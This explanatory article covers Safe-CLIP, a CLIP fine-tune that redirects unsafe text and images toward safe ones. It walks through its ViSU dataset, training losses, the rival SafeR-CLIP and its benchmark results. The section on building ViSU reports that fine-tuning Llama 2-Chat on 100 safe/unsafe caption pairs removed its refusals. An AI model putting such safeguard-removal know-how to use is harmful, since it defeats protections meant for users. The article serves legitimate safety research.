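# Safe-CLIP: fine-tuning CLIP to steer unsafe text and images towards safe ones

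## CLIP, unsafe content and the paired data Safe-CLIP learns from

Safe-CLIP is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model that represents text and images in one shared space and is used in image search, generation and captioning. CLIP's training data came from the web and included unsafe material. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) retrained the model so that it represents an unsafe caption or picture like a safe one with a similar scene. The group, mostly at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, presented the method at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024.

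This kind of retraining needs matched examples that pair a harmless scene with an unsafe version of it, in both text and images. No such collection existed, so the group generated one automatically and named it ViSU, for Visual Safe-Unsafe.

### How CLIP puts text and images in one space

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, the researchers looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms, taken mostly from Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each term.

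CLIP consists of two neural networks. The text encoder turns a caption into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the image encoder does the same for a picture. All embeddings have the same length, so CLIP can compare any caption with any picture by computing their cosine similarity. This ranges from -1 to 1 and is highest when the two embeddings point in the same direction.

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. The two encoders embed everything in the batch, which gives $N \times N$ similarities between images and captions. Only $N$ of these belong to true pairs. Each training step raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the other $N^2 - N$. With $v_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $t_i$ for that of its caption, the loss for the images is

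$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(v_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from exact ones. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption out of the $N$ in the batch, and the loss falls as that probability approaches 1. A second term scores all $N$ images against each caption in the same way, and CLIP's loss is the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs.

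CLIP can classify images even though nobody labels the objects in its training pictures. To tell cats from dogs, one embeds the image and the captions "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", then picks the caption whose embedding is closer to the image's. Researchers use this method, called zero-shot classification, to check how much general ability a modified CLIP has kept.

Other systems reuse CLIP's encoders unchanged. An image search tool can embed its whole collection once, then embed each query and return the nearest pictures. Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly released image generator, embeds a prompt with CLIP's text encoder and uses the embedding to guide the picture it generates. LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, uses CLIP's image encoder to process them. Such systems were trained on CLIP's embeddings and depend on where CLIP places text and images,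 so an association between a harmless phrase and unsafe pictures carries over into all of them. For the same reason, a corrected encoder that leaves safe inputs where they were can replace the original without retraining the rest of the system.

CLIP is also used, less visibly, to filter the web data on which image generators train. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out that this amounts to deployment, which OpenAI had ruled out. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP places every deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope. Even so, the download page for one version of CLIP shows more than six million downloads in a month.

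### What the web data contained

OpenAI's announcement of CLIP describes the training data as "unfiltered, highly varied, and highly noisy", though according to the model card, OpenAI crawled only websites that had policies against excessively violent and adult images. Later open versions of CLIP had less protection against such images. The version used in Stable Diffusion 2.0 learned from part of LAION-5B, a web collection whose creators flagged potentially inappropriate images but left them in.

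Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that such material can surface without anyone asking for it. They retrieved the 100 LAION images closest to the phrase "japanese body" in CLIP's space. Ninety percent showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% when they repeated the search for 50 countries. Stable Diffusion, which had trained on that data, produced nudity in over 75% of its images for the phrase, compared with a 50-country average of 35%. The search result shows what a user would get, but it depends on what LAION contains as well as on how CLIP arranges it, so it does not measure CLIP alone.

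There are several remedies besides changing CLIP. One is to filter the training data. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images before training its image generator DALL·E 2, according to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, and LAION (2024) took LAION-5B offline in December 2023 and released a revised version after removing illegal content. Safe Latent Diffusion, by Schramowski and colleagues, leaves the image generator's weights unchanged and steers each image away from a written list of concepts as it is generated. ESD, by Gandikota and colleagues, fine-tunes the generator to erase a concept given only its name. Its training target is the prediction of a frozen copy of the generator, pushed away from the concept, as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) explains. Finally, a classifier can check finished outputs and withhold the unsafe ones. Stable Diffusion comes with such a checker, but Schramowski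 and colleagues found a public website that was producing images the checker would have blocked, apparently without restriction.

Safe Latent Diffusion and ESD protect only image generators, not search or captioning, so Poppi and colleagues chose to work on the encoders. They consider cleaning data at web scale ineffective in practice. They also advise against removing all unsafe content from the training data, because their fine-tuning can only redirect concepts the model has already learned.

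### Twenty categories of "unsafe"

Poppi and colleagues count content as NSFW ("not safe for work") if it falls into any of twenty categories. For comparison with earlier work they also sort the twenty under seven broader headings:

| Broad heading | Categories in ViSU |
|---|---|
| Violence | violence, brutality, cruelty, abuse, harm, suffering, humiliation |
| Illegal activity | theft, vandalism, weapons, drug use, illegal activity |
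| Shocking | blood, bodily fluids, obscene gestures |
| Sexual | nudity, sexual |
| Hate | hate |
| Harassment | harassment |
| Self-harm | suicide |

Schramowski and colleagues wrote the list as a text prompt for their own method. They modelled it on the content policies of services such as DALL·E and noted that users could add or remove terms. Their prompt had "child abuse" where ViSU has "abuse". They also cautioned that inappropriateness depends on the viewer and the setting, since a professional artist and a four-year-old need different things.

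ViSU spreads its examples evenly over the twenty categories, so about a third of its unsafe captions are meant to fall under violence, a quarter under illegal activity and a tenth under sexual content. Pornography, which "NSFW" usually suggests, is therefore a minor part of the dataset.

The categories also differ in what makes content unsafe. Nudity is a visible property of a picture, and one can usually remove it by clothing the people without changing anything else. A weapon is an object, and whether it is objectionable depends on where it is. A rifle in a museum case differs from one in a classroom. Theft is harder to judge from a picture, because a photograph of someone carrying a television out of a house may show a burglary or a house move, depending on who owns the television. Removing the theft from a caption about a robbery may also leave little of the scene, so it is not obvious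 what the safe counterpart should be. Some of the failed pairs discussed below involve theft.

### Building ViSU

Each of the roughly 165,000 entries in ViSU is a quadruplet: a safe caption, its safe image, an unsafe version of the caption, and an unsafe image made from that version. The safe captions and images come from COCO Captions, a standard collection of photographs of everyday scenes with descriptions, but Poppi and colleagues had to generate the unsafe ones.

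They started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, a language model that Meta had trained to refuse requests for harmful text. They curated 100 pairs of safe and unsafe captions, some written by hand and some drafted by another language model, balanced them across the twenty categories, and fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on them. This was enough to undo the refusals, and the tuned model could also write unsafe text on themes the examples didn't cover.

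The next stage aimed at unsafe captions that stayed closer to the original scene. Poppi and colleagues had the tuned model write two unsafe versions of the same safe caption and ranked the two automatically. The score of an unsafe version $t^\star$ of a caption $t$ was

$$\text{rank}(t^\star, t) = \text{sim}(t^\star, t) + \text{nsfw}(t^\star)$$

The first term is the cosine similarity of the two captions under the original CLIP text encoder, and the second is 1 if OpenAI's GPT-3.5 classified the new caption as NSFW and 0 otherwise. They then applied Direct Preference Optimization, a training method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. The method normally relies on human preferences, but they used the score instead.

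The NSFW label is worth a full point, and two rewrites of one caption will seldom differ by that much in similarity. So when GPT-3.5 labelled only one of them unsafe, that one was nearly always preferred, even if it had changed the scene and the other had kept it. Similarity decided the ranking only when both rewrites got the same label, and then the better of two poor matches still counted as preferred.

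Once the generator was finished, the group ran it over the COCO captions, requesting a randomly chosen category each time. A publicly available diffusion model, tuned to produce unsafe images, then made an image from each unsafe caption. The model did not receive the original photograph, so any resemblance between the safe and unsafe images had to come through the two captions. In every quadruplet the safe image is a photograph and the unsafe one is synthetic, so an encoder can tell them apart by a cue unrelated to safety. Tests on real unsafe photographs are therefore more informative about the image encoder than tests on ViSU.

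### How good the pairs are

Poppi and colleagues checked the unsafe captions with GPT-3.5, a smaller classifier (DistilBERT) tuned to detect adult content, and Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity. They compared the captions with I2P, Schramowski and colleagues' benchmark of 4,703 user-written prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images.

| Captions or prompts | NSFW by GPT-3.5 (%) | NSFW by DistilBERT (%) | Toxicity |
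|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, untuned | 9.3 | 37.8 | 7.7 |
| After the 100 pairs | 75.0 | 75.9 | 30.6 |
| After automatic ranking (ViSU) | 79.1 | 80.9 | 31.3 |
| I2P | 13.9 | 52.8 | 14.9 |

Nearly all of the rise came from the 100 pairs. GPT-3.5's verdicts were the training signal for the last step, so its scores are not an independent measure of that step, though DistilBERT shows a gain of about the same size. The gap to I2P is less impressive than it looks, because Schramowski and colleagues collected prompts based on the images that result from them, including prompts that seem harmless as text. That benchmark therefore has a low share of openly unsafe text by design.

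Two image classifiers flagged 77.9% of the images generated by the chosen diffusion model, compared with 43.8% of those Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated from the same captions.

The group also asked 20 people to evaluate 1,000 quadruplets. They judged 89.6% of the unsafe captions and 73.2% of the unsafe images to be unsafe. They found 82.8% of the caption pairs coherent in meaning, and 82.4% of the unsafe images coherent with their captions. On another 1,000 pairs of rewrites, they agreed with the automatic ranking 76.4% of the time.

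These figures are mixed evidence that the data are sound, though Poppi and colleagues take them as confirmation. Over a quarter of the supposedly unsafe images did not strike people as unsafe, and training on those teaches the image encoder to shift the embeddings of harmless pictures. About one in six caption pairs did not share a scene, which would be some 28,000 quadruplets if the sample is typical.

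Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues at the University of Central Florida make these mismatches a central criticism in *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), which proposes a rival way of fine-tuning CLIP. Their leading example is a ViSU pair that matches an unsafe caption about a gun on a table beside a child with a safe one about a cake on a table beside fruit. The rewriting that produced the unsafe caption kept the table but added the child. An encoder trained on this pair learns to represent a child near a gun as a cake beside fruit, although ViSU contains safe captions about children sitting at tables with food that would fit much better. Another pair matches a man stealing from a cash register with a man on a snowboard in mid-air.

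Yousaf and colleagues illustrate the problem with four mismatched pairs, three of which involve stealing. They chose these examples to support a criticism, so the pairs don't show how errors are distributed, but they are what one would expect if some categories have no natural safe version. Yousaf and colleagues do not count how often mismatches occur, so the best available figure is still the one-in-six from the original user study.

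The mismatches affect testing as well as training. The ViSU test set measures whether an unsafe query leads to its own safe counterpart, so even a good model will fail if the counterpart shows an unrelated scene. Yousaf and colleagues therefore built a separate test set, NSFWCaps. They took images and captions from NoCaps, which includes many objects rare or absent in COCO, and used a larger language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, to add an unsafe element to each caption while keeping the rest. For example, it added a handgun next to a vase of white flowers on a table. They then created the unsafe images with an image generator tuned for unsafe content. From about 4,500 candidates, they discarded images that two classifiers did not flag as unsafe, then kept the captions most similar to their originals within each category, which left 1,000 quadruplets.

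The average similarity between safe and unsafe captions is 0.81 in NSFWCaps and 0.62 in ViSU, as measured by JINA-CLIP, another model of the CLIP family. A high score for NSFWCaps was partly guaranteed, because its thousand caption pairs were selected using the same measure, while ViSU was left unfiltered. The gap still matters in practice, because failures on NSFWCaps are easier to attribute to the model. But NSFWCaps is also an easier test in one respect, because removing an added handgun is simpler for an encoder than finding the innocent version of a robbery.

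### What the authors released

Poppi and colleagues released ViSU's captions but withheld the unsafe images. Verified researchers can request the captions through a form if they declare that they will use them only for research. The group's laboratory, aimagelab, explains in its *Model Card* (2024) that it withheld the images because they are extreme enough to cause harm and distress, and publishing them would be irresponsible. The group also promised never to release the language model that writes the unsafe captions.

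The group published the random seeds and instructions for the images so that others could reproduce the dataset. Because the image generator is also public, a researcher with access to the captions can recreate most of what the group withheld, so preventing misuse depends largely on the request form. Yousaf and colleagues chose a similar policy for NSFWCaps, making the unsafe captions available for research and keeping the unsafe images private.

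The four fine-tuned models, released in July 2024, are openly available under a licence that excludes commercial use. Three of them match the encoders in particular versions of Stable Diffusion and LLaVA.

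## Redirection and preservation: how the fine-tuning works

To slot into Stable Diffusion or LLaVA, the new encoder has to leave ordinary inputs where they were, and Poppi and colleagues made this part of the goal of their fine-tuning. Let $T_0$ be the original text encoder, $T$ the fine-tuned one, and $c$ a function that removes the unsafe content from a text and keeps the rest. For an unsafe caption $t^\star$, they want

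$$T(t^\star) \approx T(c(t^\star)) \approx T_0(c(t^\star))$$

where $\approx$ stands for high cosine similarity. The left-hand approximation means that the new encoder ignores the unsafe part of the caption. The right-hand one means that it represents the cleaned caption as the original CLIP did. The goal for images has the same form, with encoders $V$ and $V_0$ and a function that cleans pictures.

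Stable Diffusion learned to turn the output of $T_0$ into pictures, so an embedding close to the one $T_0$ gives "a man holding an umbrella" should produce roughly that picture, whichever encoder computed it. If the fine-tuning had moved unsafe captions to an unused part of the embedding space, the generator would receive embeddings unlike any in its training, with unpredictable results. The same reasoning applies to LLaVA and the image encoder.

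The fine-tuning relies on the quadruplets in ViSU because no function exists that can clean an arbitrary text or picture. It treats the safe caption in each quadruplet as the cleaned version of the unsafe one. For example, ViSU pairs a caption about a robbery with one about a snowboarder, so the encoder learns to represent the robbery as snowboarding.

### The four losses

Before fine-tuning, Poppi and colleagues copy CLIP's text encoder $T$ and image encoder $V$. The copies, $T_0$ and $V_0$, stay frozen and supply the targets for training $T$ and $V$. Quadruplet $i$ in a batch of $N$ consists of a safe caption $t_i$, its image $v_i$, an unsafe caption $t_i^\star$ and an unsafe image $v_i^\star$.

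Cosine redirection moves each unsafe caption towards its safe caption, and each unsafe image towards its safe image:

$$L_{\text{redir,cos}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(T(t_i^\star),T_0(t_i)\big)+\cos\big(V(v_i^\star),V_0(v_i)\big)\Big]$$

Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as similarity rises. It reaches its minimum of -2 when every unsafe embedding points in the same direction as its target.

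Contrastive redirection works across text and images. It matches unsafe captions with safe images, and unsafe images with safe captions, using the same kind of loss as CLIP's original training. For embeddings $a_i$ from an encoder in training and frozen embeddings $b_i$, define

$$C(a,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\cos(a_i,b_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(a_i,b_j)/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(\cos(a_i,b_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(a_j,b_i)/\tau)}\right]$$

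The two fractions are the probability of picking the right $b$ for a given $a$, and the right $a$ for a given $b$. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{redir,con}} = C\big(T(t^\star),V_0(v)\big)+C\big(V(v^\star),T_0(t)\big)$$

Each term trains one encoder against the frozen copy of the other, so the targets do not move during training.

The preservation losses have the same structure, with safe inputs in place of unsafe ones:

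$$L_{\text{pres,cos}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(T(t_i),T_0(t_i)\big)+\cos\big(V(v_i),V_0(v_i)\big)\Big]$$

$$L_{\text{pres,con}} = C\big(T(t),V_0(v)\big)+C\big(V(v),T_0(t)\big)$$

The cosine preservation loss keeps the embeddings of safe captions and images close to those from the original CLIP, while the contrastive preservation loss keeps each safe caption matched to its own photograph. The total loss is a weighted sum of all four redirection and preservation losses. The paper gives no values for the weights or for the temperature $\tau$, though the group has released its code.

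The cosine and contrastive losses complement each other. A contrastive loss depends only on the relative similarities within a batch, so it can fall without an unsafe caption moving close to its safe counterpart. A cosine loss sets a target direction for each embedding, but doesn't measure whether similar captions remain distinguishable. Neither constrains an embedding's length. Length doesn't affect search by cosine similarity, but a generator uses the embedding's raw values, so only testing can show how well the new encoder works with one.

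Both captions in a quadruplet have the same targets, $T_0(t_i)$ and $V_0(v_i)$, so an encoder that met the goal perfectly would give both captions the same embedding. None of the four losses compares an unsafe caption with an unsafe image. Training separates the two only indirectly, by moving each towards safe content.

### Leaving out some of the losses

To see what the losses contribute, Poppi and colleagues retrained the model once without the two redirection losses and once without the two cosine losses. They did this for ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP they used in most of their experiments, and for ViT-H/14, a larger open version that supplies the text encoder for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

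The table gives R@1, the percentage of queries for which the correct image ranks first, when captions are used to search for images in the ViSU test set of 5,000 quadruplets. For safe captions, the gallery contains only safe images. For unsafe captions, it contains both safe and unsafe images, and the correct result is the safe image from the same quadruplet.

| Training | ViT-L/14, safe captions | ViT-L/14, unsafe captions | ViT-H/14, safe captions | ViT-H/14, unsafe captions |
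|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.8 | 2.0 | 49.9 | 1.5 |
| Without redirection losses | 49.9 | 1.6 | 50.0 | 1.3 |
| Without cosine losses | 41.9 | 8.2 | 35.4 | 8.1 |
| All four losses | 45.9 | 8.0 | 48.3 | 13.6 |

Without the redirection losses, CLIP matches unsafe captions to their safe counterparts no more often after fine-tuning than before. Further training on harmless material is therefore not enough to make it redirect unsafe captions.

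Removing the cosine losses hurts ViT-H/14 more than ViT-L/14. In ViT-L/14, it makes almost no difference for unsafe captions, but lowers R@1 for unsafe images from 19.1 to 13.7. In ViT-H/14, R@1 for search with safe captions drops to 35.4, far below the original model, while the full method stays within two points of the original.

Poppi and colleagues also argue that redirection alone would inevitably damage the encoders' performance on safe inputs. This is plausible, but neither experiment tests it. Leaving out the cosine losses removes both one redirection loss and one preservation loss, and the group reports no run with only redirection.

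"Preservation" is also a slightly misleading name, because training ViT-L/14 with the preservation losses alone raised its R@1 for safe captions from 36.8 to 49.9. The score rose because contrastive preservation amounts to more CLIP training on COCO photographs, and the test photographs come from the same collection. The full method scores 45.9, which is higher than the original model but four points lower than training on the same data without redirection.

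The preservation losses protect CLIP's general ability less well outside COCO. Yousaf and colleagues also trained CLIP with only these losses and measured its zero-shot classification on eleven datasets, including photographs of cars, flowers and textures. Average accuracy fell from 74.3% to 67.3%, so some of the damage to general ability comes from fine-tuning on this data even without unsafe content.

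### Training set-up and the two versions

Poppi and colleagues chose ViT-L/14 because Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses its text encoder and LLaVA uses its image encoder. They trained both encoders with low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction, $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. They used a rank of 16, so $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, this reduces the number of trained values from a million to 32,000. Adding $BA$ to $W$ after training gives a model of the same size and shape as the original.

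The fine-tuning uses the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 quadruplets. It takes about four hours, with about ten passes through the data at about 24 minutes each, according to *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, 2025), which presents a later model called HySAC.

Poppi and colleagues first posted the method on 27 November 2023 in *Removing NSFW Concepts from Vision-and-Language Models*. That version fine-tuned only the text encoder. The group regarded text as the main entry point for image search and generation, and its training data did not yet include unsafe images. A safer text encoder would not have helped LLaVA, which processes pictures with the image encoder alone, or searches that start from an unsafe picture. For the 2024 version, the group added unsafe images to ViSU and fine-tuned both encoders.

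The losses for the text encoder are the same in both versions, since the 2024 version also trains it against a frozen image encoder. As expected, the two text encoders perform almost equally in Stable Diffusion v1.4. With prompts from I2P, classifiers flagged 21.9% of the images made with the 2023 encoder and 22.2% of those made with the 2024 encoder.

In the search results, Safe-CLIP's R@1 for unsafe captions fell from 17.7 in the 2023 paper to 8.0 in the 2024 one, but the original CLIP's score also fell, from 7.0 to 2.0, because the test had become harder. The group made the unsafe images for the 2023 test with Stable Diffusion, but for the 2024 test it used a model that follows unsafe captions more closely. The newer images fit the queries better, so they are harder for safe images to outrank.

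### When a good match counts as a mistake

The contrastive redirection loss treats one safe image as the correct match for each unsafe caption and every other image in the batch as wrong, even those that would fit just as well. Yousaf and colleagues started from this weakness when they developed SafeR-CLIP, a rival method presented at the AAAI conference in 2026.

Take an invented example. An unsafe caption describes a man threatening someone with a knife in a kitchen. Its assigned safe image shows a man cooking, and a different quadruplet in the batch has a photograph of a man slicing bread. Either would be a reasonable replacement. Suppose the caption has a similarity of 0.25 with the assigned image and 0.24 with the other. Counting only these two images, and with $\tau$ set to 0.07, the loss for choosing the image is

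$$-\log\frac{\exp(0.25/0.07)}{\exp(0.25/0.07)+\exp(0.24/0.07)} = \log\left(1+\exp\left(-\frac{0.01}{0.07}\right)\right) \approx 0.62$$

Guessing at random between the two images would give a loss of 0.69, so this result is poor, even though the encoder has placed the caption near two suitable scenes. To reduce the loss to 0.05, the gap between the similarities would have to grow from 0.01 to about 0.21. Training widens the gap by pulling the caption towards the image of the man cooking and pushing it away from the image of the man slicing bread. With only two images, the push is exactly as strong as the pull.

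How often this happens depends on the data. If one safe image in a hundred suited a given unsafe caption, a batch of 128 would contain at least one suitable image besides the assigned one about 72% of the time.

The same mistake can occur in CLIP's original training, since two photographs in a batch may fit one caption, but the caption usually describes its own photograph best. In Safe-CLIP's fine-tuning, an unsafe caption describes a scene that no safe photograph shows, so the safe image assigned to it may fit no better than several others.

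The assigned counterpart may even fit an unsafe caption worse than other safe captions do. In the published version of their paper, Yousaf and colleagues report a similarity of 0.46 between the unsafe caption about a gun on a table beside a child and its assigned counterpart, about a cake beside fruit. Three other safe captions, all about children at tables, score between 0.65 and 0.67. Safe-CLIP pulls the unsafe caption towards the cake, and if the pictures of the children are in the same batch, it pushes the caption away from them.

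### SafeR-CLIP's three changes

SafeR-CLIP replaces the contrastive redirection loss with one that has a single wrong answer, the unsafe item from the same quadruplet. For the text encoder, the loss for one unsafe caption is

$$\ell = \log\Big(1+\exp\big(\cos(T(t^\star),V_0(v^\star))-\cos(T(t^\star),V_0(\hat v))\big)\Big)$$

where $v^\star$ is the unsafe image, in the position the original CLIP gave it, and $\hat v$ is the safe target. The image encoder has a matching loss with captions and images swapped. Other safe images do not appear in the formula, so this loss never pushes the knife caption away from the man slicing bread.

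Suppose the caption has a similarity of 0.30 with its unsafe image and 0.25 with its safe target. The loss is $\log(1+e^{0.05})$, or about 0.72. If training lowers the unsafe similarity to 0.10 and raises the safe one to 0.30, the loss falls to $\log(1+e^{-0.20})$, or about 0.60.

Yousaf and colleagues also change the target. They use the original text encoder to compare each unsafe caption with every safe caption in the dataset, and choose the closest. That caption and its photograph then replace the assigned ones in both redirection losses. For the gun beside a child, the new target is a child sitting at a table with food. The matching happens once, before training, so it does not slow training down. The matching uses only captions, even when choosing the target for an unsafe image.

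Their last change is to train on easy pairs first. They sort the pairs into easy, medium and hard by how similar the two captions are, because a more distant target requires a larger change to the encoder. The first pass through the data uses only easy pairs, the second adds the medium ones, and the remaining seven use all of them.

Yousaf and colleagues tested the changes by adding them one at a time. The columns for unsafe queries give R@1 on the ViSU test set.

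| Method | Unsafe caption to safe image | Unsafe image to safe caption | Average zero-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP, retrained | 14.5 | 23.8 | 52.2 |
| With the new loss | 28.0 | 22.1 | 56.4 |
| With nearest safe targets as well | 27.9 | 25.0 | 58.6 |
| With easy pairs first as well | 27.9 | 24.6 | 60.2 |

The new loss accounts for about half of the eight-point gain in accuracy and nearly doubles the score for unsafe captions. Yousaf and colleagues attribute this to the removal of false negatives, meaning suitable items that the training treats as wrong. But the new loss is also much weaker, because it doesn't divide the similarities by a temperature. In the invented examples above, widening the gap in the right direction by 0.01 lowers Safe-CLIP's loss by about 0.06 and SafeR-CLIP's by only 0.005. A weaker loss would by itself change the encoder less, and Yousaf and colleagues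 found that SafeR-CLIP's weights stayed closer to the original CLIP's throughout training. Separating the two explanations would require adding a temperature to the new loss or weakening the old one.

Choosing better targets added 2.2 points of accuracy but did not improve results for unsafe captions on ViSU. The test may understate the benefit, since it counts only the originally assigned image as correct, even when that image is a poor match. Yousaf and colleagues also tried using the new targets only in the loss across text and images, while keeping the assigned ones in the cosine loss. The two losses then pulled the same input towards different scenes, and R@1 for unsafe images fell from 24.6 to 18.7.

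Starting with easy pairs added another 1.6 points of accuracy. This gain is the least certain, because all the runs used the same random seed and there is no estimate of how much the results vary between runs.

Yousaf and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP as the baseline for their comparison instead of using the version that Poppi and colleagues released. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 48, as they did for their own method. The retrained model's R@1 for unsafe captions was 14.5, compared with the 8.0 that Poppi and colleagues reported. The unsafe test images may differ slightly, as the original CLIP also scored a little higher in the newer test, at 2.8 instead of 2.0. Even so, the difference suggests that the original training settings were far from ideal, and that Safe-CLIP's losses did not cause all of its weakness.

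SafeR-CLIP keeps both of Safe-CLIP's preservation losses, and the contrastive one can still push a safe caption away from a suitable photograph from another quadruplet. With all three changes, the model's average accuracy is 60.2%, still below the 67.3% that CLIP had after training with the preservation losses alone.

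## What changes in search, image generation and captioning, and what it costs

Poppi and colleagues tested their fine-tuned encoders in image search, Stable Diffusion and LLaVA, replacing only the encoder each time. Unsafe output fell in all three, by a sixth to more than nine tenths depending on the test. Other researchers later found that the encoders had also lost a good deal of CLIP's general ability.

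### Searching among real unsafe photographs

The unsafe images in ViSU are synthetic, so the group built a search test from real ones. They took 1,000 images from each of three sources: the training data of NudeNet, a nudity detector; a public list of links to pornographic images ("NSFW URLs" below); and the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), whose pictures show things like harm and discrimination. They mixed each set of 1,000 with 10,000 random images from LAION-400M, an earlier LAION collection, and treated the LAION images as safe.

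The queries were unsafe ViSU captions about sex and nudity for the first two sources, and unsafe ViSU captions from the other eighteen categories for SMID. The group also ran the search in reverse, using the unsafe photographs to search a gallery of unsafe ViSU captions and 10,000 LAION captions. The table gives the percentage of queries whose top result was unsafe. DataComp is a version of CLIP whose creators filtered unsafe content out of its training data.

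| Query | Source of unsafe images | CLIP | DataComp | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | NudeNet | 57.1 | 55.6 | 8.4 |
| Caption | NSFW URLs | 55.2 | 49.7 | 9.8 |
| Caption | SMID | 47.8 | 64.0 | 16.7 |
| Image | NudeNet | 65.6 | 61.4 | 28.8 |
| Image | NSFW URLs | 57.4 | 56.2 | 24.7 |
| Image | SMID | 41.4 | 45.6 | 34.5 |

Poppi and colleagues summarise these results as reductions of more than 45 points for retrieved images and more than 30 points for retrieved text in all three settings. Their own SMID figures show smaller drops in unsafe results, of 31.1 points for caption queries and only 6.9 for image queries. The larger ViT-H/14 did better on SMID images, where unsafe results fell from 50.7% to 24.7%, so the weak image-query result partly reflects the choice of encoder.

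Unsafe images make up 1,000 of the gallery's 11,000, so a random pick would be unsafe about 9% of the time. Safe-CLIP's scores on the two pornographic sources are close to that. It has therefore lost nearly all of CLIP's tendency to return sexual images for sexual captions, but an encoder that could no longer interpret such captions would score the same. The test doesn't check whether the safe result is relevant to the query. Poppi acknowledges this in the 2025 HySAC paper and explains that no dataset pairs real unsafe images with related safe ones.

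DataComp's results support the group's doubts about filtering. Filtering the training data does not train a model to avoid unsafe pictures. If a query describes nudity and the gallery contains nude images, a model that matches text to images well will tend to return them.

### The same test in three papers

Two later papers repeated the search and obtained very different numbers. These are the percentages of unsafe top results for caption queries with NudeNet images:

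| Test run for | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 57.1 | 8.4 | 85% |
| HySAC | 21.8 | 7.4 | 66% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 99.6 | 43.1 | 57% |

All three papers used the same original CLIP, so the spread from 21.8% to 99.6% must come from differences in the test. For HySAC, Poppi used 5,000 unsafe ViSU captions as queries without matching them to the images. Only about a tenth of ViSU's captions are sexual, and a caption about theft will rarely retrieve a nude photograph. The SMID results fit this explanation. The matched captions for SMID already covered eighteen of the twenty categories, and the two papers report similar figures, 47.8% and 44.8% for CLIP and 16.7% and 16.6% for Safe-CLIP.

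Yousaf and colleagues say their test follows the original one, with 10,000 LAION distractors, and do not explain why CLIP returned unsafe items so much more often. They also used a version of Safe-CLIP they had retrained, so the 43.1% reflects both a different test and different training.

Comparisons within the SafeR-CLIP paper are more reliable. SafeR-CLIP returned fewer unsafe items than the retrained Safe-CLIP in all six settings. Its rate of unsafe results was 27.0% for caption queries with NudeNet images. For SMID image queries it was 3.1%, compared with 14.2% for Safe-CLIP and 96.3% for CLIP. Fine-tuning on safe data alone had little effect on the pornographic sources, where at least 91% of top results remained unsafe.

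SafeR-CLIP's largest gain was on NSFWCaps, Yousaf and colleagues' own test set of closely matched pairs. Its R@1 for finding the matching safe image from an unsafe caption was 79.5, compared with 35.4 for Safe-CLIP and 3.8 for CLIP. With safe captions, SafeR-CLIP scored 81.8, so adding an unsafe detail to a caption hardly affected how often the model found the right image.

### Generating images

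To test image generation, Poppi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the new text encoder and generated five images for each prompt. To identify unsafe images, they combined the results of NudeNet and Q16, a classifier that covers a wider range of unsafe content. They also tested negative prompts, which specify what the generator should avoid, and Safe Latent Diffusion, a method by Schramowski and colleagues that steers the image during generation. The table gives the percentage of images flagged as unsafe.

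| Method | I2P prompts | ViSU prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 35.7 | 26.2 |
| with Safe-CLIP | 22.2 | 3.6 |
| with negative prompts | 24.4 | 16.9 |
| with Safe Latent Diffusion (strong) | 13.5 | 5.6 |
| with Safe Latent Diffusion (strong) and Safe-CLIP | 13.0 | 1.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| with Safe-CLIP | 17.2 | 2.2 |
| with Safe Latent Diffusion (strong) | 12.4 | 8.0 |
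| with Safe Latent Diffusion (strong) and Safe-CLIP | 16.6 | 2.6 |

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Safe-CLIP removed 86% of the unsafe images on ViSU prompts but only 38% on I2P prompts. The same language model wrote the ViSU test prompts and the training captions, in the same plain style. The I2P prompts came from users of image generators, who favour words such as "realistic", "detailed" and "portrait". I2P is therefore a better guide to real use, and more than one in five images generated from its prompts with Safe-CLIP were still unsafe.

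I2P is also harder because many of its prompts look harmless as text. The preservation losses may lead the encoder to leave the embedding of such a prompt unchanged, including the association that leads to an unsafe image. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the difference in style without openly unsafe prompts written by users.

Safe Latent Diffusion, at 13.5%, did better than Safe-CLIP on I2P, probably because it acts on the image during generation and doesn't depend on recognising unsafe text. Safe-CLIP had the lower rate on ViSU prompts. Combining the two gave the best results with Stable Diffusion 1.4, though on I2P the combination was only half a percentage point better than Safe Latent Diffusion alone.

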